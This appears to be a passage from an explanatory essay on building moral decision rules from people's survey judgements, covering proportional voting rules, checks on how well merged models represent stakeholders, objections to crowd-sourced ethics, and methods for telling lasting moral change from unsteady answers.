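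The loss can be much larger in language models, because developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues show that under such a limit, the worst-case loss from the usual method of training on a single reward can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method based on maximal lotteries, still achieves the best possible factor. Halpern and colleagues report that developers often replace split votes with the majority's answer before fitting the reward, which discards even more information about disagreement.

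A language model can also give different people different responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use this to extend the same guarantee to every group the developer names in advance, even if the groups overlap. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. For the worst-served group, the best single choice would have been 1.08 times as good as what the method gave them, compared with 1.28 times for Nash learning, which treats everyone alike. But this works because one person's coffee doesn't affect anybody else, whereas two groups who disagree about who should get a kidney can't each have their own outcome.

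### Letting the minority win some of the time

When a decision binds everyone, a minority can still get its way in some of the cases. Chandak and colleagues study voting rules that keep track of who has won before. In each case, people say which alternatives they approve. Suppose ten people face ten cases, and seven of them always want one alternative while three always want another. A plain vote would give the majority all ten. Three other rules give the minority three:

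- Sequential Phragmén treats each decision as a load of 1, shared among the people who approve it, and chooses so that the largest resulting load is as small as possible. After two wins, each member of the majority carries 2/7. A third win would raise this to 3/7, but a win for the minority puts only 1/3 on each of its members, so the minority wins the third case. It also wins the sixth and one of the last two.
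- The Method of Equal Shares gives everyone a budget of 1. In this example each decision costs 1, and the rule picks the alternative whose supporters pay the least per person. The majority pays 1/7 each and runs out of money after seven cases, so the minority decides the last three.
- Proportional Approval Voting chooses all the decisions together. A person's first win counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, and the rule maximises the total over everyone. Seven wins for the majority and three for the minority give the highest total.

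Only the first rule suits a hospital that doesn't know how many cases it will face, because the second requires knowing the number of cases in advance and the third requires knowing what every case will be.

Sequential Phragmén also protects groups that agree only some of the time. If 30% of voters all approve the same alternative in half of the cases, then at least 15% of all decisions (rounded down to a whole number) will be ones that someone in the group approves, though not necessarily the same person each time. Proportional Approval Voting guarantees that a single member of the group will approve at least that many.

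This lowers average satisfaction. In the example, the average person gets their way in 70% of cases under the plain vote and in 58% under the other rules, but the two groups in that example never agree on anything. Chandak and colleagues also tested the rules on ballots from US elections in 15 counties in California and Colorado. Proportional Approval Voting spread satisfaction more equally than the plain vote, with almost no loss in the average.

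In the Moral Machine test, where each country was represented by one voting model, the proportional rules distributed satisfaction much more equally than the plain vote or the pooled model, and left the less satisfied countries better off. They can't have raised average satisfaction above the plain vote's, which is always the highest possible. Because the voters were countries, the test shows that outvoted countries gained, but not what happens to a minority within a country, whose answers had already been merged into the country's model.

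Chandak and colleagues note that no proportional rule can completely prevent exaggeration. Under Sequential Phragmén, for example, someone can withhold approval from an alternative that will win anyway, so that they carry none of its load and have more influence over later cases. Whoever sets the order of the cases may also be able to change the results.

### When a consistent rule matters more

A defender of majority rule can object that taking turns may treat identical cases differently. Suppose two patients compete for a kidney in March, and two others with the same features compete for one in April. Under Sequential Phragmén, the sicker patient might get the kidney in March and the healthier one in April, because by then it was the minority's turn. The sicker patient in April would lose the kidney for a reason that had nothing to do with either patient. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge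 that decisions are often not completely separate, and suggest that voters could adjust their votes to keep the results consistent. Models fitted to people's judgements won't make that adjustment unless the developer builds it in.

The objection is stronger when one side thinks a consideration should never count. If 30% of people want cars to spare women before men, a proportional rule might let gender decide some crashes. The other 70% could reasonably deny that discriminating some of the time is a fair compromise. There is also a practical argument for consistency, because pedestrians need to know how cars will treat them.

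Taking turns makes more sense for food donations, because the same organisations are candidates again and again, no single delivery matters very much, and the charity wants to spread the food around anyway.

Averaging people's weights is a compromise for decisions about kidneys and cars. It treats identical cases identically, and in the 70–30 example it still decides 26% of the disputes in the minority's favour. But the minority keeps this share only if the majority answers honestly.

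## Checking the rule and asking whether it has authority

After merging everyone's models, a developer has a rule that can decide cases, but doesn't know how well it represents the people whose judgements it was learned from. It makes sense to check the individual models first, because their errors affect everything that follows, and to show the rule to the stakeholders last. Even a rule that passes every check may lack the authority to decide who gets a kidney, since the people it represents may be wrong.

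### Predicting answers the models haven't seen

The developer sets aside some of each person's answers, fits that person's model to the rest, and counts how many of the set-aside answers the model predicts correctly. If a model that gives everybody the same weights does equally well, the individual model has learned nothing useful about the person. A perfect score is unlikely because people don't always give the same answer to the same question.

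The result for one person is very rough, because a model that is right 80% of the time in the long run can easily score anything from 60% to 95% on 20 reserved answers. Totals for a whole group are more reliable. The developer should report them for every group that is large enough, since the models can have a good overall average and still get one group's views wrong.

Equal accuracy for every group can still be misleading. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups. Group A supports proposal 1 and opposes proposal 2, and group B holds the opposite views. A model that predicts 50% support for both proposals in both groups is equally inaccurate for each group, so comparing accuracy reveals no unfairness, even though the predictions make two opposed groups look identical.

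### How accurate predictions can misstate what a group thinks

Lequeu and colleagues studied online consultations, where thousands of people submit proposals and vote on each other's. Nobody can read every proposal, so platforms such as Polis and Remesh predict the missing votes. The results can affect policy, as when Taiwan used Polis to help shape its regulation of Uber. The study used only votes for or against single proposals and discarded the pairwise answers that Remesh had collected. It is still relevant to a moral decision rule that combines votes from models of individual people, because those votes are also predicted.

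An invented example shows how such predictions can go wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 people support a proposal. One model correctly predicts the votes of 80% of supporters and 80% of opponents, so it predicts 68% support (64 supporters plus 4 misclassified opponents). Another model gets 60% of supporters and all opponents right, so it predicts 48% support. Both have a balanced accuracy of 80% (the average of the accuracy for supporters and the accuracy for opponents), but the second model wrongly predicts that most people oppose the proposal.

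To detect such distortions, Lequeu and colleagues supplemented balanced accuracy with measures of the group's views:

| Measure | What it tests | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate hit ratio | The share of proposals whose approval rate, after filling in the missing votes, is plausible given the votes people actually cast | No model above 95% on any consultation |
| Consensus distortion | The largest error in any group's approval rate for a proposal, averaged over proposals | 21.7 percentage points |
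| Community stability | Whether clusters of people who vote alike survive the filling-in (0 is chance, 100 is identical clusters) | 22.9 |

They compared several kinds of model on 14 consultations, holding out 15% of the votes for the final test. Balanced accuracy was a poor guide to the other measures. Across all combinations of model and consultation, it explained only 5% of the variation in the hit ratio, 14% in community stability and 13% in consensus distortion between political groups. The most accurate model, a neural network called SBGCL, ranked fifth on the hit ratio and community stability, and sixth on consensus distortion. The STUMP models, which combine the text of proposals with voting patterns, were slightly less accurate but distorted the group's views much less.

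Giving the models more votes per person improved balanced accuracy and reduced consensus distortion, but it hardly changed the hit ratio or community stability. So collecting more answers may not be enough to fix the problem.

The new measures have weaknesses too. Even perfect predictions would have a hit ratio of only about 95% when people have cast few of the possible votes, so a score just below that isn't a sign of distortion. A program that ignored who was voting and filled in approvals at random at the observed rate would also score very well. Consensus distortion is hard to estimate because two of the three consultations that recorded people's politics averaged less than one hidden vote per proposal. Lequeu and colleagues left out ineligible proposals, but many of the group percentages probably still depend on very few votes. The size of the distortions is therefore uncertain, but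 this doesn't affect the central finding that predictions can be accurate for individuals and still distort the group's views.

One precaution is to keep the predicted probabilities. Lequeu and colleagues converted every prediction to a yes or a no. If a model correctly gives each of 100 people a 70% chance of agreeing, rounding gives an estimate of 100% support, while averaging the probabilities gives 70%.

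### Comparing the rule with people's own decisions

The developer should also ask stakeholders to decide some realistic cases, each presented with all its alternatives. Each person can rank the alternatives, and the developer can apply the system's voting rule to these actual rankings. If the winner differs from the system's choice, the fault lies in the individual models or in the summary model that replaced them. The stakeholders could instead discuss each case and decide together, but a difference might then also mean that discussion changed their minds or that they don't accept the voting rule.

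The car, kidney and food projects don't seem to have published a test of this kind. Even a small test could expose a serious fault, but it couldn't rule out rare ones. If the system and the stakeholders agree on all of 60 cases, they might still disagree on 5% of cases in the long run. Contested cases should make up much of the test, since almost any method gets the easy ones right.

The developer should separately count the cases where the rule contradicts a unanimous judgement, because no respondent agrees with the rule's ordering there. With a panel, the developer can find the pairs that every member orders the same way and count how many the rule reverses, as Nasipuri and colleagues did for political statements. With a million respondents, a threshold such as 95% agreement is more practical than unanimity.

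The developer can do part of this check by reading the list of weights, without collecting new answers. Nearly everyone agrees that it is worse to kill one more person, and a linear rule respects this only if every additional human victim lowers the score. If the weight for killing a criminal plus the weight on the total number of characters were positive, the rule would make the car kill two criminals rather than one.

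### Changing the sample and the method

A rule is a weak basis for a decision if slightly different respondents would have produced a different rule. To test for this, the developer can draw a new sample of the same size from the existing respondents, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once, and rebuild the rule from it. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often the result changes for each test case. If 23 stakeholders with equal votes split 13 to 10 on a case, about a quarter of the new samples will reverse the result. The system could refer such cases to a person.

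Resampling can't make up for people the developer failed to ask. If drivers are over-represented among the volunteers, they will be over-represented in nearly all the new samples.

The developer should also run the same cases through several ways of merging people's answers. With Dana, Eli and Farah, pooling the answers gave the kidney to the sicker patient, but averaging them gave it to the healthier one. Reporting how many cases depend on the method at least shows how much the developer has decided on the public's behalf.

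In *Beyond Predictions*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) automate this comparison. In one test, a bank, an applicant and a regulator have different preferences about loans, and the researchers compare five compromise rules with strategies that pursue a single goal. More training data and better predictive models made the single-goal strategies more accurate and profitable, but brought no comparable gains on other measures, such as fairness. They also didn't clearly change how the compromise rules compared with the other strategies. The researchers invented the stakeholders' preferences, so the test shows how the rules behave but not what real banks or applicants would accept.

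Their program gives each rule a weighted total of its results and picks the rule with the highest total. For each measure, it first sets the worst rule's result to 0 and the best rule's to 1. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and fairness 0.4. Rule A scores 80 on accuracy and 60 on fairness, and rule B scores 70 and 69. Rule A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If the developer adds a third rule that scores 20 and 60, rule B's accuracy becomes 0.83 on the new scale, and B beats A by 0.9 to 0.6. The Borda count has the same defect, since adding a losing option can change which option wins. Somebody also has to choose the weights, so the disagreement over rules becomes a disagreement over weights.

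### Asking the stakeholders to review it

The last check is to show stakeholders what the rule does, including cases where it goes against their own answers. A doctor who says "I would never have chosen that" about her own model has found a fitting error, which the developer can correct. If she says that the model is right about her but the panel's decision is wrong, she is objecting to the merging or has been outvoted, and changing the rule would take influence away from someone else.

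Favourable reviews need some caution too, because the food project's participants had spent hours with the researchers before they praised the result. Vineis and colleagues report a stronger criticism, that stakeholders need power over a system's monitoring and auditing as well as a say in its design. A single review before launch doesn't give them that power.

### The objection that the public may be wrong

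These checks test whether the rule represents people faithfully. Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that a faithful rule could be morally terrible. Moral Machine respondents favoured the fit and the wealthy, and were more willing to sacrifice people who were old, overweight or homeless. Jaques considers many of these preferences repugnant, and notes that the US Constitution protects minorities because a majority's preferences don't reliably show what should be done. Predictive tests don't guard against this problem, because a rule scores well on them even when it is correctly predicting a prejudice.

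Jaques also thinks the website encourages the prejudice it records. If respondents know only that one victim is a doctor and the other is homeless, they will use that difference to choose. The website's categories place businesspeople above people with no stated occupation, though there is no reason to value every businessperson above every teacher. Jaques concludes that the questions guarantee wrong answers. That conclusion goes too far, since respondents also preferred to save more lives, but the argument behind it is a good reason not to treat every recorded preference as a considered moral view.

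Unprejudiced people can still be uninformed. Someone who compares kidney patients online may never have spoken to a patient or a surgeon, and doesn't hear other respondents' reasons. Etienne's *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* describes theories of computational social choice, which deal with algorithms for merging preferences, as a great danger for democracies. An election is more than a count of opinions, because voters can argue beforehand, know that the result will bind them, and can vote differently next time. Moral Machine visitors were using a website built to study opinions, and nobody had asked them to make policy.

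### When the question is about one crash

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to the dilemmas themselves, arguing that using trolley problems to validate decision-making algorithms misapplies a philosophical thought experiment. Jaques argues that the mistake is to turn a judgement about one crash into a rule for all crashes. A person in a single emergency might reasonably save a baby instead of an elderly pedestrian, but a car manufacturer that adopts this as a rule changes the risks for every elderly person who goes out.

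Jaques imagines a supermarket car park where children run about safely while cars swerve into old people. If cars always avoided people in the road by driving onto the pavement, pedestrians would be safer walking in the road. A rule that counts illegal crossing against pedestrians amounts to a death penalty for jaywalking. Jaques would rather ask how to prevent the dilemma, for instance with guard rails and better crossings, and suggests that chance might decide the remaining cases.

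The car park example exaggerates the effect of a rule like the one Noothigattu and colleagues propose. Such a rule applies only when a crash is unavoidable, so cars wouldn't constantly swerve towards old people. But in those few crashes it would still shift risk from the young to the old, and no respondent sees the total shift when judging a single crash. Developers can partly meet this objection by asking people to compare the overall results of policies, as Zilberstein and colleagues did for heart transplants. Respondents would still need to know how each policy might change people's behaviour.

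### Whether mistakes cancel out

One reply to the charge of prejudice is the hope of Conitzer and colleagues that individual mistakes cancel out. To see how far this helps, suppose there is a correct weight $\beta^*$ for some feature and that person $i$'s weight is

$$\beta_i=\beta^*+b+e_i$$

Here $b$ is an error that everyone shares and $e_i$ is that person's own error. If the personal errors are independent, average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, the mean of $N$ people's weights has an expected squared error of

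$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

More respondents reduce the second term but leave the first untouched.

Merging judgements by voting can make a shared prejudice more harmful. Suppose that each of 101 people independently has a 70% chance of judging an ordinary case correctly, but only a 30% chance in the one-fifth of cases where a shared prejudice matters. One person is right 62% of the time overall. A majority vote is right in nearly all the ordinary cases and wrong in nearly all the others, so it is right about 80% of the time. Merging has improved average accuracy, as Conitzer and colleagues hoped. But a patient who is the target of the prejudice would have a 30% chance of fair treatment from one randomly chosen person, and almost no chance from a majority vote.

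The reply also assumes that disagreement comes from error. If Farah and Dana have different values, averaging their weights produces a compromise, and there may be no correct weight for the average to approach.

### Putting principles and law first

Another reply is that the learned rule was never meant to be the final authority. Noothigattu and colleagues use it only as a fallback, and describe their approach as a foundation to which people could later add ethical principles. For example, a legislature could forbid cars to consider age or wealth.

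This deals with prejudices that somebody has recognised and put into a rule, but the learned weights still determine everything else. In the earlier example of a car with three paths, the car stayed off the pavement as the law required, but killed two pedestrians whom it would have spared if they had been crossing legally. Jaques's objection to executing jaywalkers therefore applies even when the car obeys the law.

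Adding principles also changes where the rule gets its authority. If an ethics board decides which public preferences count as prejudice, that authority no longer comes from public opinion alone. This may well be an improvement, but the board then has to justify its choices.

### What would decide instead

Objections to a learned rule are less persuasive if the alternative is worse. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. The surgeon was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. A rule that hundreds of people helped build might easily do better.

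A hospital committee could also write a points system in advance, after hearing from patients and doctors, for the surgeon to follow at 3 a.m. The surgeon's story supports deciding the policy beforehand, but it doesn't establish whether the policy should come from experts, a public survey or both.

In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, Conitzer (2024) gives seven reasons for automation but does not claim that its benefits outweigh its harms. Three of them (speed, the number of decisions and complex calculation) match the situations that Freedman and colleagues described. The others are that a computer may predict consequences better than people can, that a fixed procedure is more transparent, that people judge badly when tired or personally involved, and that automation saves money.

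Conitzer's case for transparency fits learned moral rules particularly well. Auditors can test a system on many invented cases, and nobody can bribe it. A short list of weights is also much easier to inspect than a surgeon's private reasoning. The system may still be biased, as Conitzer acknowledges, but an auditor has a better chance of detecting the bias.

The reason for automating a decision also affects how much damage a bad rule can do. When a system makes many small decisions, people can review a sample of them, and should review a larger sample when each decision matters more. In a kidney exchange, a committee can compare the computer's matching with one that people have chosen. A car that must act within a fraction of a second leaves no time for review, so Conitzer sees no inherent limit on how bad the consequences could be.

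### Who answers for the decision

Review matters partly because somebody has to take responsibility. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) warns that people who run an AI system can escape guilt by shifting the moral burden to the program. Conscience also motivates people to spend time on serious decisions, but less so when they only approve a recommendation. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that people are reluctant to accept AI as a moral decision-maker, partly because they want accountability when the stakes are high.

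A rule learned from many people makes it especially easy for everyone involved to blame someone else. The hospital can say it followed the rule, the developer can say the rule reflected public opinion, and each respondent can say they only answered a survey. Publishing the weights explains a decision but doesn't make anyone answerable for it. The hospital could name an official who approves the rule, can suspend it, and must explain decisions based on it to patients.

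Giving that official the power to change individual decisions would bring back the favouritism and corruption that a fixed rule can prevent. As a compromise, Conitzer suggests letting people overrule the system only if a supermajority of human judges agrees. That could work for many decisions about scarce housing, where there is time to hear an appeal. A kidney doesn't stay usable for long, so the judges would have to do most of their work by examining test cases and changing the rule before it decides a real case.

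## Telling a change of moral view from an unsteady answer

A rule that represented people well when they answered the survey may stop doing so if their moral views change. The obvious check is to ask the same people the same questions again, but some answers will differ even if nobody's views have changed. Suppose someone choosing between two kidney patients gives their usual answer 90% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of their answers differ if exactly one of them is the unusual one, which has a probability of

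$$2\times 0.9\times 0.1=0.18$$

So if a developer repeats a question and 18% of people switch, it's possible that nobody has changed their mind.

Response instability is how often a person departs from their own usual answer, which here is 10%, not 18%. Researchers can underestimate it when they repeat a question only a few times, because they have to treat whichever answer was more common as the usual one. Someone who answered by flipping a coin would appear to give their "usual" answer 66% of the time, on average, over six repetitions.

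### Unsteady answers about kidneys

Boerstler and colleagues designed their kidney study to measure this. They recruited 30 people for a first version and 82 for a second, and analysed only those who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first and 52 in the second. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which were the same in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

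People departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time on easy comparisons, and 12–14% of the time on the three hard comparisons in the larger study. Of the 52 people, 47 changed their answer to a repeated comparison at least once.

Difficulty is a better explanation for unsteady answers than carelessness. The closer the two patients' scores were in a person's fitted model, the less steady that person's answers were (the correlation between score difference and steadiness was 0.43). The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern even for people whose weights never change. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason, since people took a median of eight seconds on the hard comparisons when they gave their unusual answer and six when they gave their usual one. In the larger study, they also had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

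Boerstler and colleagues also looked for model instability, meaning disagreement between models fitted to one person's answers at different times. Models fitted to two sessions of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. Some disagreement is inevitable with only 60 answers per session. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule. Models fitted to these participants' sessions agreed on about 88% of pairs.

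They take the gap between 80% and 88% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But real people sometimes answer inconsistently, which would make the fitted models differ between sessions even if each person's underlying weights stayed the same. The simulated participants had no such noise in their answers, so a fairer baseline would add it while keeping their weights fixed.

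Models of different people agreed on 73–75% of pairs, only slightly less than single-session models of the same person did. This comparison understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so had much more data than the single-session models.

### A larger study of the same question

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study with many more people. Participants made 60 comparisons per session between patients described by eight features, and 404 of the 1,410 participants gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. In the easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four favoured each. Average response instability ranged from 6%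 to 20% and was lowest for the two easiest comparisons.

To measure model instability, Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each session and compared its predictions with those of the person's other session models on 10,000 random pairs of patients. They corrected for agreement by chance:

$$\text{model stability}=\frac{p_{\text{observed}}-p_{\text{chance}}}{1-p_{\text{chance}}}$$

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance would produce 50%, their stability is 0.6. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (a correlation of −0.12). If the only differences between sessions were independent noise, models from sessions a week apart would agree as well as those from sessions a day apart, so the decline is some evidence that people's answers drifted. But the correlation is weak, and tiredness with the survey, which would also grow over time, could explain it.

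Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median on each measure of stability. In the table, "features used" means how widely a person's fitted model spread importance across the features.

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Models across sessions | People | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Few, and fewer over time |
| Steady | Unsteady | 49 | More at first, but fewer over time |
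| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Many throughout |
| Unsteady | Unsteady | 153 | The most, with changing importance |

The researchers next tested how well AI models could predict each group's answers. They fitted one model, a neural network that gives each patient a score, separately to each participant. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. The gap was only 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's pooled answers, but that model made more errors than the neural network for every group.

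The 16-point gap doesn't show that anyone's values changed, because random departures from a fixed view are just as hard to predict. Keswani and colleagues got more informative evidence by fitting the neural network to a single session and testing it on later ones. In three of four tests on the group that was unsteady on both measures, errors increased with the number of questions since training. Those models seem to have gone out of date, though these results can't show why.

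### Why choices don't reveal their cause

Keswani and colleagues propose a different mechanism for each pattern. People with steady answers came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. Those with unsteady answers but steady models kept weighing many features, which probably left them with many close calls. People who were unsteady on both measures kept changing how much weight they gave each feature, perhaps because they judged every case afresh or answered partly at random.

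The evidence for the last mechanism is weaker than it looks. The researchers measured how much the features' importance changed by adding up the squared changes from each session to the next, and this running total correlated strongly with time (0.74). But a running total of squares can't go down, so it would also rise for someone whose weights only fluctuated around fixed values.

The first mechanism shows that the same choices can have different causes. Suppose a participant considers years of life gained, dependents and drinking in her first session, but only years gained by her fourth. She may be tired and have stopped reading the other features. Making 200 choices may have taught her that she cared only about years gained all along. Or she may have changed her values and now believe that hospitals shouldn't judge patients' drinking or family life. Her answers could be identical in all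 three cases, but a developer would want to use the first session if she was tired and the last session otherwise.

Participants who completed all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. Those with the steadiest answers said they used more features than their choices reflected. This fits tiredness or habit slightly better than a change of values, because people who had deliberately decided to ignore some features would presumably have said so. However, the difference between groups was only borderline significant, and people can misreport how they decide.

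None of this is norm change, which is a lasting shift in how a population judges a kind of case. The study spanned at most about two weeks, and people who completed all five sessions took just over eight days on average. It also measured individuals separately. If half the participants had come to care more about dependents and half less, the population's overall view might not have changed.

### What a third answer adds

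Two surveys aren't enough to tell a change of moral view from an unsteady answer, even if they are months apart. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), experts scored proposals again after about three months, and only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same. The paper interprets this as judgement evolving over time, but two scores can't show whether a change lasted.

Asking people a third time can help tell a change of view from an unsteady answer. Suppose 1,000 people each give their usual answer 90% of the time and never change their minds. About 180 of them switch answers between the first and second surveys. In the third survey, about 90 of these return to their first answer and 90 keep their second, because the unusual answer was equally likely to come first or second. Now suppose 50 of the 1,000 do change their minds between the first two surveys. The number who switch rises only to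 about 212, but 122 of them keep the new answer and 90 go back. The surplus of 32 indicates lasting change, since we would expect no surplus if nobody had changed their mind, however unsteady their answers were.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, describe an equation from their earlier work that expresses the same idea. If $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are a person's answers in three surveys, the expected third answer is

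$$E(y_3)=\alpha+\beta\,(\phi\, y_2+(1-\phi)\,y_1)$$

If $\phi$ is 0.5, the older answer predicts the third answer as well as the newer one does, which suggests that people vary around a settled view. If $\phi$ is close to 1, the newer answer predicts the third better, so changes tend to last.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, surveyed people three times, with 6–8 days between surveys. Participants rated six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. 288 people completed the first two surveys, and 241 of them also completed the third. Between the first two surveys, 14% of the ratings moved from one side of the scale to the other, as we would expect if people gave their usual answer about 92% of the time.

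Participants who had changed sides, or moved to or from a neutral answer, had about five times the odds of doing so again in the third survey as those who had not. That looks more like wavering than settling on a new view. About 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, but they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes in the ratings.

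Even when researchers know what caused a change, they need a follow-up to find out whether it lasts. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that talking to a chatbot about moral transgressions slightly shifted how severely people wanted to punish them, but the overall shift had disappeared two weeks later. The lasting changes in the title were in other judgements. A developer who had surveyed these people only on the day of the conversation might have updated the rule to match a temporary effect.

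### Moral attitudes over years

Vaisey and Kiley applied a more general version of their method to the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their attitudes and behaviour for decades. They used 183 questions put to three groups of respondents, each interviewed three times about two years apart. This produced 536 sets of data, one for each question that each group answered. In 71% of them, the best explanation was that people had settled views and departed from them only temporarily. Lasting change was the better explanation in 16%, and the rest were unclear.

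Most of these questions aren't moral dilemmas, and the three that showed lasting change in every group were about reading newspapers, owning guns and going to bars. But the proportion of questions that fitted settled views was even higher for gender (89%) and civil liberties (86%). The method can't measure how many people changed, so the 16% may reflect change in only small minorities.

However, the earlier study, *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, found signs of lasting change on some questions about gay rights. Four years may also be too short to detect many changes. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from longer-running surveys that attitudes and values change after major life transitions.

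A population can change its views even if the individuals in it don't. In Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman's *Is Utilitarian Sacrifice Becoming More Morally Permissible?* (2018), younger people were more willing than older people to accept sacrificing someone for the greater good. To test whether people become less accepting as they age, the researchers asked one group about several dilemmas again after eight years, and found no overall change. A recent sample was also more accepting than an earlier sample of the same ages. This suggests that newer generations differ from older ones, although the samples may also have differed in other ways.

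Change of this kind tends to be slow. Suppose 40% of current adults accept such a sacrifice, 60% of each new generation do, and 2% of adults are replaced every year. Overall acceptance then rises by only about four percentage points in ten years.

A difference between samples is easily mistaken for a change over time. The Irish Times' *Would you kill one person to save five?* describes a survey of 70,000 people in 42 countries, 51% of whom endorsed the sacrifice in the footbridge version of the trolley problem. The article presents this as showing how far opinion has shifted, but a single survey can't show that without an earlier one that asked comparable people comparable questions.

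The Moral Machine website collected answers for years, but its data has a similar limitation. If later visitors were more willing to sacrifice old people, that might be because the website was attracting a different sort of person. No comparable long-run evidence seems to exist for kidney allocation either.

### A survey that could separate the causes

To detect norm change, a developer could repeatedly ask a fixed panel the same anchor questions over years, put those questions to fresh samples of people who have never seen them, and record people's reasons.

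The panel should answer some anchor questions twice in the same session. Moral views rarely change within half an hour, so differences between the two sets of answers show roughly how unsteady people's answers ordinarily are. The anchors should include both easy and close comparisons. Answers to close comparisons are noisy, but they respond to small changes in people's weights. Easy comparisons produce so little noise that unsteadiness would be unlikely to explain a fall in agreement from 99% to 90% on one of them.

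Some anchors should also be repeated in different words. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies people's ratings of language model conversations and of potentially harmful requests. It recommends identical repeats to detect people who have no real opinion, and reworded repeats to detect people who form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. One person in its data rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Neither kind of repeat would detect a change in what a word means to people, which is a risk over many years. If people began to use "heavy drinker" for someone who drinks less than the term implies now, their answers could change even though their moral views hadn't.

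Discarding the least consistent people can change the result, because they may hold different views from those who remain. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the requests. The less consistent half had rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

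The fixed panel lets researchers count how many people keep a new answer in the third survey. It also measures overall shifts more precisely than separate samples do. If 1,000 people answer an evenly divided question twice and 18% of them switch, the change in overall support has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. With two separate samples of 1,000, the margin is about 4.4 points.

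But a panel gets older, and its members get used to the questions. Many also drop out. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in the study by Keswani and colleagues, only 132 completed all five sessions. Fresh samples, recruited in the same way each time, help to separate these effects from a change in the population:

| Fixed panel | Fresh samples | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
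| No lasting shift | No shift | Unsteady answers only |
| Lasting shift | No shift | Practice, tiredness, dropout or ageing |
| No lasting shift | Shift | New generations or migrants have changed the population |
| Lasting shift | Similar shift | Many people have changed their minds |

When only the panel's answers shift, the developer can compare its members with people in the fresh samples who were born in the same years. Both groups have aged equally, but only the panel has taken the survey before. If their answers are similar, ageing is the likelier explanation for the shift. If they differ, taking the survey before has probably affected the panel's answers.

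The table can't show why people changed their answers. When someone changes an answer, researchers could show them both answers and ask which one they now stand by and why. "I didn't notice the number of dependents" points to inattention, "I've read that dialysis is harder on older patients" to new information, and "I no longer think drinking should count" to a change of values.

People may invent such explanations after choosing, and *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* suggests that the criteria experts report may partly be rationalisations of this kind. The developer can test an explanation by checking it against the person's other choices. If someone says that drinking should no longer count, they should also stop favouring lighter drinkers in new comparisons, and they should still not favour them in the next survey.

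## Revising the rule when norms change

The rule keeps using the weights it learned from earlier answers, even when a developer has good evidence that people's moral views have shifted. Noothigattu and colleagues collect comparisons once, and their four steps don't include an update. According to Keswani and colleagues, collecting moral preferences only once is the standard approach.

The papers that introduced the car, kidney-exchange and food rules don't report anyone later re-fitting those rules because views had changed, although an organisation could have done so without publishing it. The food project came closest when its researchers retrained 13 participants' models, but they did this only to improve the models while they were still designing the system.

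The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the US rules for sharing organs. It has surveyed people in the transplant community more than once, asking which of two considerations should count more. In a conference abstract, Alcorn reports that the network adjusted the survey and its analysis each time. These adjustments improve the survey method, but they don't show whether a rule already in use still fits people's views.

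### Four reasons to revise

A rule can stop matching people's views for different reasons, and new answers to the old questions can correct it in only some of these cases.

| What changed | Do new answers to the old questions help? | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| People changed their minds | Yes | Collect answers again and refit the models |
| The population changed | Yes, though the old answers may be enough | Give each group's models its current share of the weight |
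| New kinds of case arose | No | Add features and ask about them |
| A feature became unacceptable | Often not | Remove its influence on decisions |

A change in the population can reverse a majority without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 60% of younger adults and 40% of older adults want hospitals to ignore how much a patient drinks. If younger adults grow from 40% to 70% of the population, overall support rises from 48% to 54%. A developer who kept the individual models and knows people's ages can calculate this by reweighting the models, without a new survey. But reweighting can't represent groups that the first survey missed, such as recent migrants, or a new generation that disagrees with today's young adults.

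New kinds of cases require asking people new questions. If hospitals begin to offer pig kidneys, a rule for allocating human kidneys may have to include whether a patient could take a pig kidney instead, a factor that was not in any of the old comparisons.

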